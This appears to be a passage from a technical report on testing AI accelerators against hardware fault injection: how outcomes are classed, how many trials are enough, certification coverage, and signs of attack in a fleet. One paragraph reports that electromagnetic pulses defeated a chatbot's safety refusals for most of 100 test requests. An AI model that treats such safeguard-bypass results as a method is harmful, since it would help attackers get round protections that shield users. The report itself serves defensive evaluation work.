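A test campaign should include, at random, runs with all the equipment in place but no pulse, because removing a heatsink can cause failures by itself. Horvath and colleagues paused their campaign whenever the Thor reached 90 °C.

### Sorting the outcomes

| Outcome | What the evaluator sees | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
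|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Every label and output is correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Detected | The device reports the error before anything uses the wrong value | Pass | Pass | Depends on the time lost |
| Crash | The program or device stops | Unclear | Unclear | Fail |
| Silent corruption | A wrong value and no report | Fail if it exposes protected data | Fail | Pass if the service keeps running |

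After a crash, the evaluator can't tell whether secrecy and integrity held without knowing what happened before the device stopped and what it left behind, for example in a crash file.

Studies of model reliability use similar classes for a different purpose. Chai and colleagues put crashes and reported errors in one class, and count a fault as masked if the model's output is unchanged. A fault that let a program read another tenant's page without changing its output would count as masked, even though isolation had failed. A test of memory protection therefore has to check memory as well as outputs.

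When outputs do matter, the faulty run has to be compared with a fault-free run that is otherwise identical. Horvath and colleagues recalculated each of the robot's plans without a fault, using the same images, joint positions and random noise. On the Thor, the same damage to a Llama model produced the same answers each time until the machine was restarted, and different answers afterwards. If the reference output was recorded before a restart, ordinary numerical differences could therefore look like the effects of a fault.

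### How many attempts are enough

Suppose 3,000 attempts produce no success. If the true success rate is *p* per attempt, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

> (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 attempts, it is 0.1 percent. That sounds low, but an attacker with 1,000 tries at this rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

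> 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63 percent

| Attempts without success | Highest plausible rate | Attacker with 10 tries | Attacker with 1,000 tries | Test time at 1 second each | Test time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | Over 99.9% | 5 minutes | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 50 minutes | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | 8 hours | 104 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.5 days | 2.9 years |

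The attacker's chances are the highest that are plausible given the test results, not forecasts. A slow restart hinders the evaluator as much as the attacker, so a server that takes five minutes to recover is hard both to break into and to certify. The evaluator can divide the testing among several identical machines.

Under the sample requirement for a shared card, the attacker has 500 hours. One 500-hour test without a success is weak evidence, because an attack that succeeds 95 percent of the time would still fail in one test out of 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that the attacker's chance of success is at most 5 percent, the laboratory would need 59 such tests without a success, preferably on 59 different cards because cards vary so much.

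These limits assume that the test program detects every success. If it finds only half of the errors the evaluator plants, the limit on the real success rate doubles.

When a test does produce faults, the measured rate also has a margin of error. Horvath and colleagues corrupted 17 percent of 163 model loads, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 23 percent if the loads were independent. But they pooled eleven campaigns, and loads within the same campaign may have similar outcomes. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each campaign, the 163 loads would provide only as much information as about 68 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 10 to 27 percent.

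### Common misreadings

A low average fault rate across a chip doesn't rule out a much higher rate at one position. Trouchkine and colleagues applied 27 pulses at each of 1,600 positions on the Raspberry Pi 3's chip. If none of the 27 pulses at one position has an effect, the fault rate there could still be as high as 10 percent. If all 43,200 pulses had been without effect, the upper limit on the average rate would have been 0.007 percent, but an attacker would keep the coil at the best position instead of spreading pulses evenly.

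**Success per target is not the same as success per pulse.** Horvath and colleagues tested 100 requests that a chatbot should refuse. With the Gemma model on the Orin Nano, 15 pulses per request defeated the refusal at least once for 65 of them. If all requests were equally vulnerable, each pulse would have about a 7 percent chance of success, and 50 pulses per request should have defeated 97 refusals. The actual number was 78, so some requests were much harder to affect than others, and extra attempts helped less than this calculation predicts.

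An evaluator who tries hundreds of settings during tuning and reports the best one will usually overstate its success rate, because the best result is partly due to luck. A fair estimate requires new trials with the settings fixed in advance.

A check added as a fix changes when the program reads memory, so a pulse timed for the old version may miss even if the check itself is useless. After every change, the evaluator has to search for effective settings again and spend at least as much effort as before.

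### What certificates cover

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that handles keys and encryption. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) lists physical security, non-invasive security, self-tests and the mitigation of other attacks among its areas. "Non-invasive security" here means protection against leaks through power use, timing or radio emissions, not against injected faults.

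The standard has four levels. Its requirements closest to fault injection concern environmental failure, meaning a voltage or temperature outside the normal range. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) sets out separate procedures for checking a module's protective features and for testing its response. At Level 3, a maker can choose between protection and testing. According to the consultancy Corsec's guide, *FIPS 140-3*, protection becomes mandatory at Level 4, where the standard also requires measures against fault injection. A module that shuts down when the voltage drifts too low may still fail to detect a glitch lasting a few nanoseconds, so even a Level 4 buyer should ask which disturbances the laboratory tried.

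At least one AI accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, has a FIPS certificate. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced that the chip had passed at Level 2, with certificate number 5446. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible signs but doesn't require resistance to faults. The certificate covers the chip's cryptography, so it isn't evidence that MIG or the page tables are secure. The security policy that NIST publishes with each certificate defines the module's boundary and the versions it covers.

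Those versions can be old by the time the certificate is issued. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, the H100 joined the list of modules under test in February 2024 and was still on it in July 2025. A newer NVIDIA module, the Vera PSC, entered review on 16 September 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. For the Jetson Orin, wolfSSL's *NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification* describes a validation in progress that covers wolfSSL's encryption software running on the board, not the board's own memory protection.

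Common Criteria, an international scheme, is more useful for fault attacks because it rates the effort an attack takes. Evaluators give points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attack requires. For smart cards, they score finding an attack separately from repeating it on another card, which fits the case of a stranger who studies one robot for months and then has ten minutes with another. The highest smart card rating requires every practical attack to score at least 31 points.

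No AI accelerator appears to hold a Common Criteria rating for the fault resistance of its memory isolation. A laboratory can still rate an accelerator on the Common Criteria scale without issuing a certificate, which would at least let buyers compare chips.

### Signs in the field

Operators can also look for attacks on machines in service, but ordinary failures produce the same signs.

| Sign | Ordinary cause | Attack that might cause it | What it misses |
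|---|---|---|---|
| More corrected ECC errors | Weak or ageing memory cells | Rowhammer | Faults in logic, and flips that ECC corrects wrongly |
| Uncorrected ECC error | Failing memory | Rowhammer, or a pulse at the memory | The same |
| MMU error report (Xid 31) | A bug in a customer's program | A failed attempt to misdirect an access | An access misdirected to a valid page |
| Reset or lost card | Driver bugs, overheating, power problems | A failed glitch | An attack that succeeds without a crash |

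Many edge devices lack ECC, as Horvath and colleagues point out, and so have no ECC error counts to watch.

In a large fleet, ordinary failures are frequent enough to hide the faults a careful attacker causes. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. Faulty HBM caused 72 of these and silent data corruption caused six. That is more than one HBM failure a day across the fleet, but one in about 33 years for a single GPU. These figures count only failures that stopped the training, so the total number of memory errors was probably higher.

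An operator should therefore count errors per card and per customer, not only for the whole fleet. In a fleet of that size, two independent HBM failures would occur on the same card within a week about once in three and a half years. But a failing part tends to fail again, so a repeat doesn't prove an attack. The operator can move the customer to another card and run a standard memory test on the first. If the errors stay with the card, its memory is probably failing. If they follow the customer, the operator should examine what the customer is running.

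Error records can be trusted only if the attacker can't edit them. GPUBreach and GPUThor both gained root privileges on the host, which would let an attacker delete local logs. Each machine should therefore send its error reports to a separate system as errors occur.
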